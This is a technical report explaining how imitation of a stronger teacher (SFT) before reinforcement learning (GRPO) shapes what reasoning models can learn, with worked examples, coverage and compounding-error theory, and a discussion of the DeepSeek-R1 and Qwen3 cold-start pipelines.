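# How imitating a stronger teacher affects later reinforcement learning in reasoning models

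## Learning from a teacher's solutions and learning from one's own attempts

Reasoning models are large language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers usually start from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict ordinary text, and then train it in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model (the student) imitates solutions written by a stronger model (the teacher). In the second, a form of reinforcement learning (RL), the student attempts problems by itself, a program checks its final answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) described a pipeline of this kind, and many developers have since used the same order.

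RL trains the student on solutions it writes itself, so the results depend on how SFT has changed those solutions. Good SFT can enable the student to use helpful methods, while excessive or badly chosen SFT can leave it producing nearly the same solution every time.

A single problem shows how this comes about. It appears in *DeepSeek-R1*: for a number *a* greater than 1, find the sum of the real solutions of

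$$\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x.$$

The obvious route is to square both sides twice, which gives the quartic $x^4-2ax^2-x+a^2-a=0$. An intermediate version of DeepSeek's model began this way. But squaring introduces false roots, and only one of the quartic's four roots solves the original equation. Adding up all four is a tempting mistake, which gives 0 because the quartic has no $x^3$ term.

A neater method is to set $y=\sqrt{a+x}$, so that $y^2=a+x$ and $x^2=a-y$. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $y^2-x^2=x+y$, so $y-x=1$. Substituting $y=x+1$ into $x^2=a-y$ gives $x^2+x+1-a=0$, and its only positive root, $(\sqrt{4a-3}-1)/2$, is the answer. (For $a=3$ this is 1, and $\sqrt{3-\sqrt{4}}=1$.) Suppose the teacher uses this method and the student, on its own, nearly always squares twice.

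### Imitating the teacher's trace

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program running it draws one. The teacher's written-out solution, from the first step to the final answer, is a trace. SFT shows the student the problem and the trace and adjusts the student's parameters to reduce this loss:

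$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{|\tau|}\log \pi_\theta(\tau_t \mid q,\tau_{<t}).$$

Here $q$ is the problem, $\tau$ is the trace, $|\tau|$ is its length in tokens, $\tau_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $\tau_{<t}$ is everything before it. The student's parameters, the numbers that training changes, are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(\tau_t\mid q,\tau_{<t})$ is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token given the problem and the teacher's text so far. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) average this sum over all problem-trace pairs in the training set in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-Training*.

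Suppose the student gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.80 to the tokens "Let", "y" and "=" at the start of the teacher's substitution. Their negative natural logarithms are 0.105, 2.996 and 0.223, for a total loss of 3.324. The unexpected token, "y", accounts for about nine tenths of the loss and most of the gradient. If training raises its probability from 0.05 to 0.50, its loss drops from 2.996 to 0.693.

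This works even if the student has never produced the substitution itself, because the teacher's solution already contains it. A language model gives every token some probability above zero, so training can always increase the probability of the teacher's tokens.

### Scoring the student's own attempts

In the RL stage, the student receives the problem without a trace to copy and writes several attempts, called rollouts. Suppose it writes eight, and all of them square both sides twice. Five add up the four roots and answer 0, two lose a sign, and one factors the quartic, tests the roots and keeps the right one. A checker compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

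The most common algorithm for turning these rewards into an update is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which dates from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to estimate how well an attempt should be expected to do. GRPO saves that expense by comparing each rollout with the others for the same problem. The score of rollout $i$ is its advantage:

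$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With one success in eight, $\bar r$ is 0.125 and $s$ is 0.354, if one uses the sample standard deviation as Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, does. The correct rollout then scores +2.475 and each of the seven wrong ones −0.354. With the population standard deviation, as in *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026), the figures are +2.646 and −0.378. A rare success counts for more than a common one: had four of the eight been right, each would have scored only +0.935. When all eight rewards agree, every advantage is zero, so GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards learns only from mixed groups.

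The student's parameters then move to increase the following objective:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

$G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, which is eight here, and $|o_i|$ is the length of rollout $o_i$ in tokens. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability the student now gives to token $t$ of that rollout, divided by the probability it gave that token when it wrote the rollout. Raising the ratio improves the objective when the advantage is positive, and lowering it does so when the advantage is negative.

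The clip function holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, which limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the student. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token starts at probability 0.50. If the token is in a correct rollout, raising its probability above 0.60 doesn't increase the objective any further. If it is in a wrong rollout, the same is true of lowering its probability below 0.40. The last term penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, measured by the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ and weighted by $\beta$, which some researchers set to zero.

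In the example, GRPO makes the student more likely to factor the quartic and test the roots. None of the eight rollouts uses the substitution, so it gets no score.

### Who wrote the text

*DeepSeekMath* describes SFT and GRPO with a single expression. Both take some text, compute the change to the model that would make every token of it more probable, and multiply that change by a coefficient. SFT takes its text from a dataset and always uses a coefficient of 1, whereas GRPO uses text generated by the student and a coefficient that depends on the reward and can be negative.

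In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a rule for choosing the next action, which for a language model is the next token. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) call learning on-policy when the current student sampled the text, and off-policy when the text came from elsewhere, such as a teacher, a human or an earlier version of the student. The terms describe only who produced the text, so learning can still be on-policy when a teacher evaluates it. In on-policy distillation, for example, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies target probabilities for each token.

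Off-policy text, written by the teacher, can show the student behaviour that it would not reliably produce, which is the reason for imitating a teacher. But the student then practises only continuing the teacher's partial solutions. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation*, point out that such a student gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes, and that its errors can accumulate once it has to continue from its own text. On-policy text, written by the student, matches the situations the student will meet, but it contains only what the student came up with.

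That limit is more serious the rarer the missing step is. If the student would find the substitution once in 10,000 attempts, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight rollouts would contain it. SFT can begin to raise the substitution's probability from the first teacher trace that uses it.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, compared SFT and RL directly. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model for mathematics, with each method for 120 steps. They then tested both copies on 1,000 questions, sorted by how often the original model succeeded in eight attempts. SFT brought clearly larger gains than RL on questions the original model failed in all eight attempts. RL did better on the easier questions, and SFT caused the model to fail some that it used to get right. However, eight failures are weak evidence that a question is beyond the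 model, since a question with a 10 per cent success rate produces that result 43 per cent of the time.

Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, drew 256 answers per problem from each model and grouped those with similar wording. Models after SFT had more distinct correct solutions than the base model but kept their wrong ones. Models after RL had far fewer distinct wrong solutions and somewhat fewer correct ones. Different groups had trained and released the models, so differences in training data may account for part of the contrast.

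RL may sometimes enable a model to solve problems it could not solve before. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model trained by RL on mathematics and code solved one programming question in 74 of 1,024 samples, where the base model had failed in all 1,024. However, zero successes in 1,024 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.29 per cent. Each RL update can reinforce only what is in its batch of rollouts, but training runs for many updates over many problems, and a step strengthened on one problem may then appear in attempts at another. The same RL model solved 12 questions that the base model failed, but failed 22 that the base model could sometimes solve.

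### Measuring accuracy and variety

Ordinary accuracy says little about how many approaches a student has available, and researchers therefore add two other measures. One is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If $p(x)$ is the chance of solving problem $x$ in a single attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k=\text{average over }x\text{ of }\big[1-(1-p(x))^k\big].$$

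If Model A solves one of two test problems 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other, its pass@1 is 0.45 and its pass@8 is 0.50. If Model B solves each problem 30 per cent of the time, its pass@1 is only 0.30, but its pass@8 is 0.94. Model B is therefore better when sampled repeatedly, as in RL, even though Model A is better on a single attempt. At large *k*, pass@*k* approaches coverage, meaning how much of the useful solution space a model can reach at all.

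Nobody knows $p(x)$ exactly, so evaluators estimate pass@k from a finite sample. The usual method, as set out in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) (RLVR is RL with verifiable rewards, the kind that uses a checker), draws $n$ answers, counts the $c$ correct ones and computes the chance that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ include at least one of them:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

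With one correct answer in eight, pass@4 is 1 − 35/70, or 0.5.

The other measure is token entropy, which describes how uncertain the model is about its next token. At one position it equals $-\sum_v p_v\log p_v$, where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$ and the sum runs over the vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 give an entropy of 1.04 nats, while probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.11 nats. The chance that all eight rollouts sample the most likely token is 0.4 per cent in the first case and 85 per cent in the second.

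*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) explains that entropy is a property of a position in the text, not of the token sampled there. Researchers usually average it over many positions, but Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, measured it only where the answer begins. They found 0.227 nats after one pass over the teacher's traces and 0.120 after 5.8 passes. Entropy takes little compute to measure, but it is an indirect guide to variety in reasoning, because a model can split its probability between two wordings of the same method.

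### Two opposite uses of "cold start"

"Cold start" has two opposite meanings in the literature. In *DeepSeek-R1*, "cold-start data" are the traces that the student imitates before RL begins. *Think, Look, and Revise* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, uses "cold-start SFT" in the same sense. In other papers, the phrase means the absence of that stage. In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026), the "cold-start" baseline is GRPO applied directly to the pretrained model. *Optimizing Generative Ranking Relevance via Reinforcement Learning in Xiaohongshu Search* (2025) likewise treats the cold start as a problem that SFT solves. A finding that "cold start" lowered accuracy can therefore be evidence for or against imitation, depending on the paper. From here on, this report uses the phrase in DeepSeek's sense,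 an SFT stage before RL.

### How much imitation is best?

The first stage largely determines what the second can sample. With too little imitation, the substitution may never appear in the student's eight rollouts, while with too much, all eight may repeat the same trace and earn the same reward, leaving GRPO no difference in reward to learn from. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey, reports that several passes over the data tend to help when SFT is the only training, but that some researchers who continue with RL get better results from an early SFT checkpoint (a copy of the student saved partway through training).

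Researchers still disagree about how much imitation is best before RL, partly because they measure the amount in different ways. Aphale and Liu vary the number of passes over the same traces (1.0 to 5.8), Ding and colleagues vary the number of distinct traces (about 1,000 to 889,000), and *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) varies the share of a fixed budget of 20,000 examples that goes to SFT instead of RL.

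## Theory: RL learns only from solutions the starting model can reach

How much imitation a student needs before RL depends on how often it can already solve the problems that RL will set. Suppose the student solves a certain problem with probability $p$ in one attempt, and GRPO draws a group of $G$ attempts. The attempts are independent, because the same copy of the student writes all of them. The chance that all of them succeed is therefore $p^G$, and the chance that all of them fail is $(1-p)^G$. Any other outcome is a mixed group, so

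$$P(\text{mixed})=1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers, so this is also the chance that one group for that problem changes the student. The chances for groups of eight are below.

| Success rate per attempt | All eight fail | All eight succeed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 85% | 0% | 15% |
| 0.083 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
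| 0.25 | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 43% | 57% |
| 0.98 | 0% | 85% | 15% |

The chance that a group is mixed peaks at $p=0.5$ and falls equally on both sides. Larger groups are more likely to be mixed. At $p=0.02$, using 32 rollouts instead of eight raises the share of mixed groups from 15 to 48 per cent, about three times as many for four times the computation.

Training also returns to the same problem many times. Over 20 passes with eight rollouts each, a student with a steady 2 per cent success rate has a 96 per cent chance of at least one success. The chance is 1.6 per cent for the nested-root substitution, at the rate of one in 10,000 supposed earlier. RL can therefore pick up uncommon solutions, but it will usually miss very rare ones unless something else makes them more likely first.

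You can't tell which situation a student is in from its average accuracy. For example, two models can both be 50 per cent accurate. One always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, so the attempts in each group are all correct or all wrong, and GRPO learns nothing. The other solves every problem half the time, so 99 per cent of its groups of eight are mixed. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, point out that a student with slightly lower accuracy can therefore give RL more to learn from, and found a pair of SFT checkpoints where this was true.

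### Coverage of the teacher's solutions

The success rate $p$ concerns one problem and counts every correct solution alike. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, instead compare everything a model might write with what its training data contain. Let $\pi_D$ be the policy that generated the data, which here is the teacher, and let $\pi$ be the student. The coverage profile at scale $N$ is

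$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D\,\|\,\pi)=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right].$$

To estimate the profile, one would draw a problem $x$, have the teacher write a response $y$, and check whether the student is at least $N$ times less likely than the teacher to write $y$. The profile is the share of draws for which this is true, so a lower number means better coverage.

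Suppose that on the nested-root problem the teacher uses the substitution with probability 0.6 and squares twice with probability 0.4, while the student's probabilities are 0.003 and 0.9. (This treats each method as a single response to keep the arithmetic short, though real methods can be worded in many ways.) The student is 200 times less likely than the teacher to use the substitution but more likely to square twice, so its coverage profile is 0.6 at $N=100$ and 0 at $N=250$.

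The scale $N$ corresponds to a sampling budget. In best-of-$K$ sampling, the student writes $K$ responses and a checker keeps the best, so with right-or-wrong rewards the expected score is simply pass@K. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for this to work. Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026), in *TailSFT*, state the sufficient half with its constants. If $\mathrm{Cov}_N\le\tfrac12$, then

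$$K\ge 2N\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

responses are enough to bring the student's expected reward within $\mathrm{Cov}_N+\varepsilon$ of the teacher's. In the example, $N=250$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$ give a $K$ of about 1,500, nearly 200 times the size of a group of eight.

The result compares the student with the teacher, so it is of little use if the teacher rarely succeeds. It also applies to best-of-$K$ sampling, not GRPO. Chen, Huang and colleagues say that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary for GRPO too, but that theorists understand this less well. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Foster and colleagues that RL methods need good coverage in many cases. In practice the teacher's probabilities are usually unknown, so researchers use pass@$K$ at large $K$ instead.

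### Why a lower loss can mean worse coverage

SFT minimises cross-entropy, the imitation loss averaged over the teacher's responses. For a fixed teacher, this equals the KL divergence between teacher and student plus a constant. The KL divergence is the mean of $\log(\pi_D/\pi)$ over the teacher's responses, and the coverage profile is the share of those responses for which $\log(\pi_D/\pi)$ is at least $\log N$. SFT can therefore lower the mean while increasing this share, which makes coverage worse.

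Suppose a teacher has one response to each problem and is always right. A broad student gives each of those responses a probability of one in 20 and otherwise fails. A narrow student copies the teacher perfectly on 90 per cent of the problems and gives the right response a probability of one in a million on the rest. The broad student's cross-entropy is $\log 20$, or 3.0 nats per response. The narrow student's is $0.1\times\log 1{,}000{,}000$, or 1.4 nats, which is better because lower cross-entropy means a closer match to the teacher.

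On a single attempt, the narrow student solves 90 per cent of the problems and the broad student solves 5 per cent. With 100 attempts at each problem, the broad student solves 99 per cent, while the narrow student still solves 90 per cent. About a third of the broad student's groups of eight attempts would contain both correct and incorrect solutions, compared with practically none of the narrow student's.

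Chen, Huang and colleagues saw the same mismatch when they trained small models on a graph reasoning task. KL divergence improved throughout training while coverage at times got worse, and at large $N$ coverage predicted pass@N better. Malladi and colleagues built a task in which each prompt describes a graph with eight valid paths. Pretraining used a randomly chosen valid path, and SFT rewarded just one. Standard SFT ended with the lowest cross-entropy and the highest pass@1, but a lower pass@8 than three variants, including TailSFT, that stopped training on traces the student already fitted well.

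The main theorem of *The Coverage Principle* is that imitation by next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage as the data grow, and does so faster than it reduces cross-entropy. In the graph task, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to response length, while the coverage profile didn't depend on length. But the theorem assumes that some model in the class being trained can match the teacher exactly, and its guarantee weakens as the number of traces falls. The guarantee is therefore weaker for a student trained for many passes over a small set, the setting where Aphale and Liu saw entropy fall.

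### How imitation errors compound

Coverage theory is about whether a student can produce a good response at all. An older theory, from robotics and driving, is about what happens when a student trained only by imitation has to act alone. For a language model, the state is the problem plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. One unusual token from the student can lead to a state that no teacher trace contains, where another error is more likely.

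Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell bounded the damage. Suppose the student departs from the teacher's choice with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $T$ steps, measured on states that the teacher visits, and that a bad step costs at most 1. In the worst case the student never recovers, so a departure at step $t$ ruins that step and all the later ones, $T-t+1$ in total. Adding this up over every step gives

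$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\le\varepsilon T^2.$$

With one departure per 10,000 steps, a task of 1,000 steps loses at most about 50 of them. A task of 10,000 steps can lose about 5,000, so a task ten times as long can lose a hundred times as many steps.

Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published a remedy in 2011, an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The student attempts the task, the teacher marks what it would have done in each state the student reached, and the student retrains on all the states collected so far. After enough rounds, the best student in the sequence loses at most $uT\varepsilon'$ more steps than the teacher, plus a constant. The term $\varepsilon'$ is the error rate that a good student could achieve on the states the students visited, and $u$ is the most steps that one mistake can lose if the teacher takes over immediately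 afterwards. If $u$ is 20, a student with the same error rate loses about 20 steps on the 10,000-step task instead of 5,000.

This better bound requires a teacher that can label whatever states the student reaches, which a fixed file of traces can't do. Averaged over the rounds, the learning method must do nearly as well as the best single student chosen in hindsight. Some student of the kind being trained must be able to fit all the collected states. Mistakes must also be recoverable, because where one wrong step ruins the whole attempt, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again.

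When a checker grades reasoning, only the final answer counts, unlike in driving. The total loss of an attempt is then at most 1, so the student's failure rate exceeds the teacher's by at most $T\varepsilon$, rather than $T^2\varepsilon$. This is still a weak guarantee for long traces. If the student departs from the teacher once per 10,000 tokens on average, a 10,000-token trace has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one departure. Some departures are harmless changes of wording and others are sign errors, so the outcome depends largely on whether the student can notice and correct a mistake.

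Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, add that a teacher's long traces often contain trial, backtracking and self-correction. A teacher may succeed with an approach where the student would get stuck, and SFT then trains the student towards text that it can rarely continue correctly on its own. On-policy distillation is close to DAgger because the teacher grades the student's own text. RL also trains on states the student reaches, but the checker only scores the final answer and doesn't provide a better next token to copy.

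### Can RL go beyond its starting model?

The formula for mixed groups treats $p$ as fixed, but RL changes the model and therefore $p$. Some researchers think RL only makes the model's existing solutions more frequent, which they call sharpening. Others think it can also produce solutions that the starting model practically could not reach.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case for sharpening. They compared base models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, code and problems with images. The RL models did better at small $k$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its RL-trained version at $k=128$. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training set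 rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 steadily fell.

A base model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning in each model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K (school mathematics) problems it had solved. The base model had at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of its 25 problems, and the RL model for 23 of its 25. They also found that the base model gave high probability to the RL model's solutions, although they checked this on only two competition problems.

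In their comparison of RL with imitation, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, had a higher pass@k than its base model at every $k$ they tried. The imitating model and the RL model came from different developers and were trained on different data, so the gap between them may not be entirely due to the training method.

Other researchers have observed this narrowing during training. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, counted how many training questions RL had solved at least once as training went on, and compared this with how many the base model solved with the same number of samples. RL was ahead at first, then slowed and finished behind.

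This is odd, because GRPO gets no reward signal from questions that the model has never solved. If training on one question didn't affect the others, the model would answer unsolved questions as before, and RL could do no worse than the base model. But Song and colleagues found that as the model settled on its answers to the questions it could solve, it also gave fewer distinct answers to the unsolved ones.

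Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the loss to continued training on problems the model can already solve. Under GRPO, every update comes from a group with at least one success. But a problem with a success rate of one in eight already has a pass@256 of almost exactly 1. Further training on it can't improve its pass@256, but does concentrate the model on the solutions it already produces most often. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over a standard set of mathematics problems and tested it on two harder benchmarks. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, pass@1 rose from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

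*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* identifies the problems most at risk as those a base model solves only occasionally, which are also the problems where repeated sampling helps most.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during RL, although the model lost a larger number that it used to solve, so a fall in the total number of solvable problems can hide real gains. They don't conclude that RL only sharpens existing abilities. But zero successes in 256 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.2 per cent, and a model with that rate gets a mixed group of right and wrong attempts about one time in 11. Some of the newly solved problems may therefore have been ones the base model could already solve occasionally, which RL reinforced in the ordinary way.

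The claim that RL can go further rests partly on prolonged training. *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported that much longer RL on a broad set of tasks solved problems that the base model failed even under extensive sampling. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes two stages to reconcile this with the narrowing. Early training favours solutions the model has already found and may narrow it, while prolonged training explores and widens it. In Chen, Zheng and colleagues' run, however, new problems became solvable mostly early on, and losses accumulated later. Their run lasted only 140 steps, so it may never have reached the proposed second stage.

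*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account, reports that the team cancelled a prolonged run because its base model solved 20 of 30 test problems within 64 attempts and its RL model solved 19. This is weak evidence, since a difference of one problem in 30 is well within chance. The team acknowledges that it never tried the prolonged recipe.

The clearest evidence that RL can exceed its starting model comes from an artificial task in which researchers could check every step. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, which might shorten "ae" to "c" or "bc" to "a". In the RL stage, the model had to reduce long strings to a single letter and was rewarded only if that letter was right. The harder strings needed more single-rule steps than the 256-token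 limit allowed, so the model had to find shortcuts, such as turning "bae" into "a" in one step.

The starting model solved none of the 32 problems on the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each problem. After RL, it reliably solved problems of this kind within 16 attempts. During training, it first got better at applying single rules, then began merging them into shortcuts at about iteration 5,000. By about iteration 12,500, valid shortcuts were more common than single-rule steps. Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, showed a similar gain when Abdulsalam and colleagues trained it to simplify logic circuits.

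The shortcuts were new, but the starting model knew every rule they combined. The hard strings were also out of its reach only under a 256-token limit, and with more room it might have solved some of them one rule at a time. Solving them is still a real gain when length and attempts are limited, as they are in RL.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines expansion as solving a problem that the base model could never solve, even with unlimited sampling. Under that definition RL can hardly ever expand anything, because every token has a nonzero probability unless the sampling settings discard unlikely ones. The useful question is whether RL can take a solution that the base model would need far too many samples to find and make it appear within a realistic number. Abdulsalam and colleagues show that it can. On ordinary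 mathematics problems, however, standard short RL runs have more often lost rare solutions than gained new ones.

### What each answer implies for the cold start

If RL only sharpens, then after SFT the model must be able to produce every method the final model will use within a few rollouts. A method like the substitution could then come only from a teacher trace, and developers should choose between SFT checkpoints by coverage or pass@k at large $k$, even if the chosen checkpoint is somewhat less accurate. They should also avoid SFT that makes the model lose methods it had after pretraining, because RL couldn't restore them.

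If RL can combine skills, SFT may only need to teach the component skills. An experiment in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) fits this view. When the student had learned enough component skills in SFT, the RL model kept its lead over the SFT model even when both had many attempts per problem, which suggests that RL had found new combinations. When SFT had instead taught the combined task directly, the SFT model caught up with the RL model within 32 attempts, so RL had only made solutions the SFT model could already reach more likely.

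Having the component skills may not be enough for RL to teach a model to combine them, however. In *Select and Improve* (2026), some students saw two-part problems during SFT and others saw only the separate parts. Both groups then trained with RL on problems with three to five parts. RL greatly improved the students that had seen two-part problems but did not improve the others, even though they had the individual skills. This conflicts with earlier work by Yuan and colleagues, who found that RL could teach a model to combine skills it already had. A cautious developer would include at least a few SFT traces that combine the skills, then use RL to teach longer combinations.

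Whether RL alone is enough also depends on the student's kind of weakness. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes work by Qin and colleagues in which RL mainly made models more reliable at carrying out plans they already had, while poor planning kept them from solving unfamiliar problems. RL alone may be enough for a student that squares twice and loses a sign, but one that never thinks of the substitution probably needs to see it demonstrated.

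### Where real training departs from the theory

The calculation for mixed groups treats each problem separately, but Malladi and colleagues note that training on easier problems may help with harder ones. If this raises the success rate on a hard problem from 0.2 to 2 per cent, the share of groups of eight that are mixed goes from 1.6 to 15 per cent, possibly before the student has solved the problem once. Abdulsalam and colleagues' RL runs depended on something similar: 60 per cent of the training problems were at the easiest level, and the trained model solved levels harder than any it had trained on. A cold start therefore only needs to make enough RL problems solvable for the gains to spread. Song and colleagues found that the loss of variety spreads in the same way.

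GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward, but this isn't true of RL in general. Chen, Zheng and colleagues gave wrong answers a reward of −1 and skipped the comparison within the group, so even a group of eight failures pushed the student away from those answers. When they trained only on all-failure groups, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This kind of update makes the failed attempts less likely but doesn't give the student an example of a better one, so it can help only if the student can already produce a better solution.

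Giving partial credit is another way around the rule. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes families of problems that the base model never solved in any sample. Training began with graded rewards and later switched to right-or-wrong ones. The model failed for a long time, then suddenly mastered the problems. Partial credit can give eight failed attempts different rewards, but it requires a checker that can grade incomplete work, which is easier to build for code with many tests than for problems with a single numerical answer.

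Models learn less from some rewarded attempts than the theory assumes. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) disputes that a model can learn any problem on which it sometimes earns a reward. A correct answer may also come from faulty reasoning. When Abdulsalam and colleagues trained their rewriting model to imitate its own successful attempts instead of using GRPO, it copied the invalid steps along with the valid ones, and its progress levelled off. GRPO did better because it also used the failed attempts, where invalid steps were more common.

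Pass@k is only a rough guide to how well a checkpoint will respond to RL. Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained students with many SFT losses, gave them identical RL on logic puzzles, and found that pass@k at large $k$ before RL didn't always predict their ranking afterwards. With Qwen3-1.7B, the loss that gave the best scores before RL gave the worst scores after it. Coverage describes what a student can sample when RL starts, but the final result also depends on how easily its parameters can still change.

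## Reports and tests of RL with and without a cold start

The simplest way to test a cold start is to run the same RL twice, once from the pretrained model and once from a copy first trained to imitate a teacher. Developers of large models seldom publish both runs, so their reports mostly describe the method they chose. Researchers have run the comparison on smaller models, and their results conflict.

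### DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Zero

In January 2025 DeepSeek released two reasoning models trained from the same pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. It trained one, R1-Zero, by RL alone. The model was prompted to put its reasoning and its answer in separate tags, and the reward combined scores for a correct answer and for following that format. GRPO compared 16 rollouts for each question. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The model's solutions grew longer, and it checked and revised its work more often.

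DeepSeek left SFT out of R1-Zero's training because the team suspected that human solutions, which often omit reflection and checking, would limit what the model explored. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore gave R1 a small cold start, for reasons that *DeepSeek-R1* describes as "primarily product-driven".

To make the traces, DeepSeek gathered thousands of problems, sampled several R1-Zero solutions to each, and kept the readable ones with correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some of these in a conversational first-person style, a language model rewrote the rest to match, and annotators checked the results. The teacher, R1-Zero, was trained from the same pretrained model as the student, and much of what the student had to learn was a writing style.

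DeepSeek also published scores for intermediate checkpoints. The checkpoint called Dev1 appears to follow the cold start, and Dev2 appears to follow the first RL stage.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero (RL only) | Dev1 (cold start) | Dev2 (cold start, then RL) | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics), % | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics), % | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
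| GPQA Diamond (science), % | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces (programming), rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 2029 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions), % | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

Dev2 still scored lower than R1-Zero in mathematics and science, and even the final R1 scored 9 points lower than R1-Zero on CNMO, a Chinese mathematics olympiad. R1 scored much higher than R1-Zero in programming and in following instructions.

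These scores are consistent with the cold start reducing mathematical ability somewhat, but they can't establish that it did, because other parts of R1's training may also have affected them. R1's first RL stage rewarded the model for staying in one language, which DeepSeek found slightly lowered performance. The final R1 then went through another round of SFT on about 800,000 examples and another round of RL.

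R1-Zero had also been trained partly by imitation. DeepSeek says that the pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, along with some web pages of answers written by OpenAI's models. Learning to predict the next token of those pages is a form of imitation.

### What later developers report

The Qwen team at Alibaba describes a similar order in its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The teacher was QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model. The team dropped problems that another of its models could answer without reasoning. It also removed solutions with wrong answers, heavy repetition, signs of guessing or a summary that contradicted the reasoning. It used only a selected part of what remained for the cold start.

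The team wanted this stage to teach basic reasoning patterns without pushing for immediate accuracy. It recommends using few traces and few training steps, so that RL has room to improve the model, but it doesn't specify how many of either in its account of the stage.

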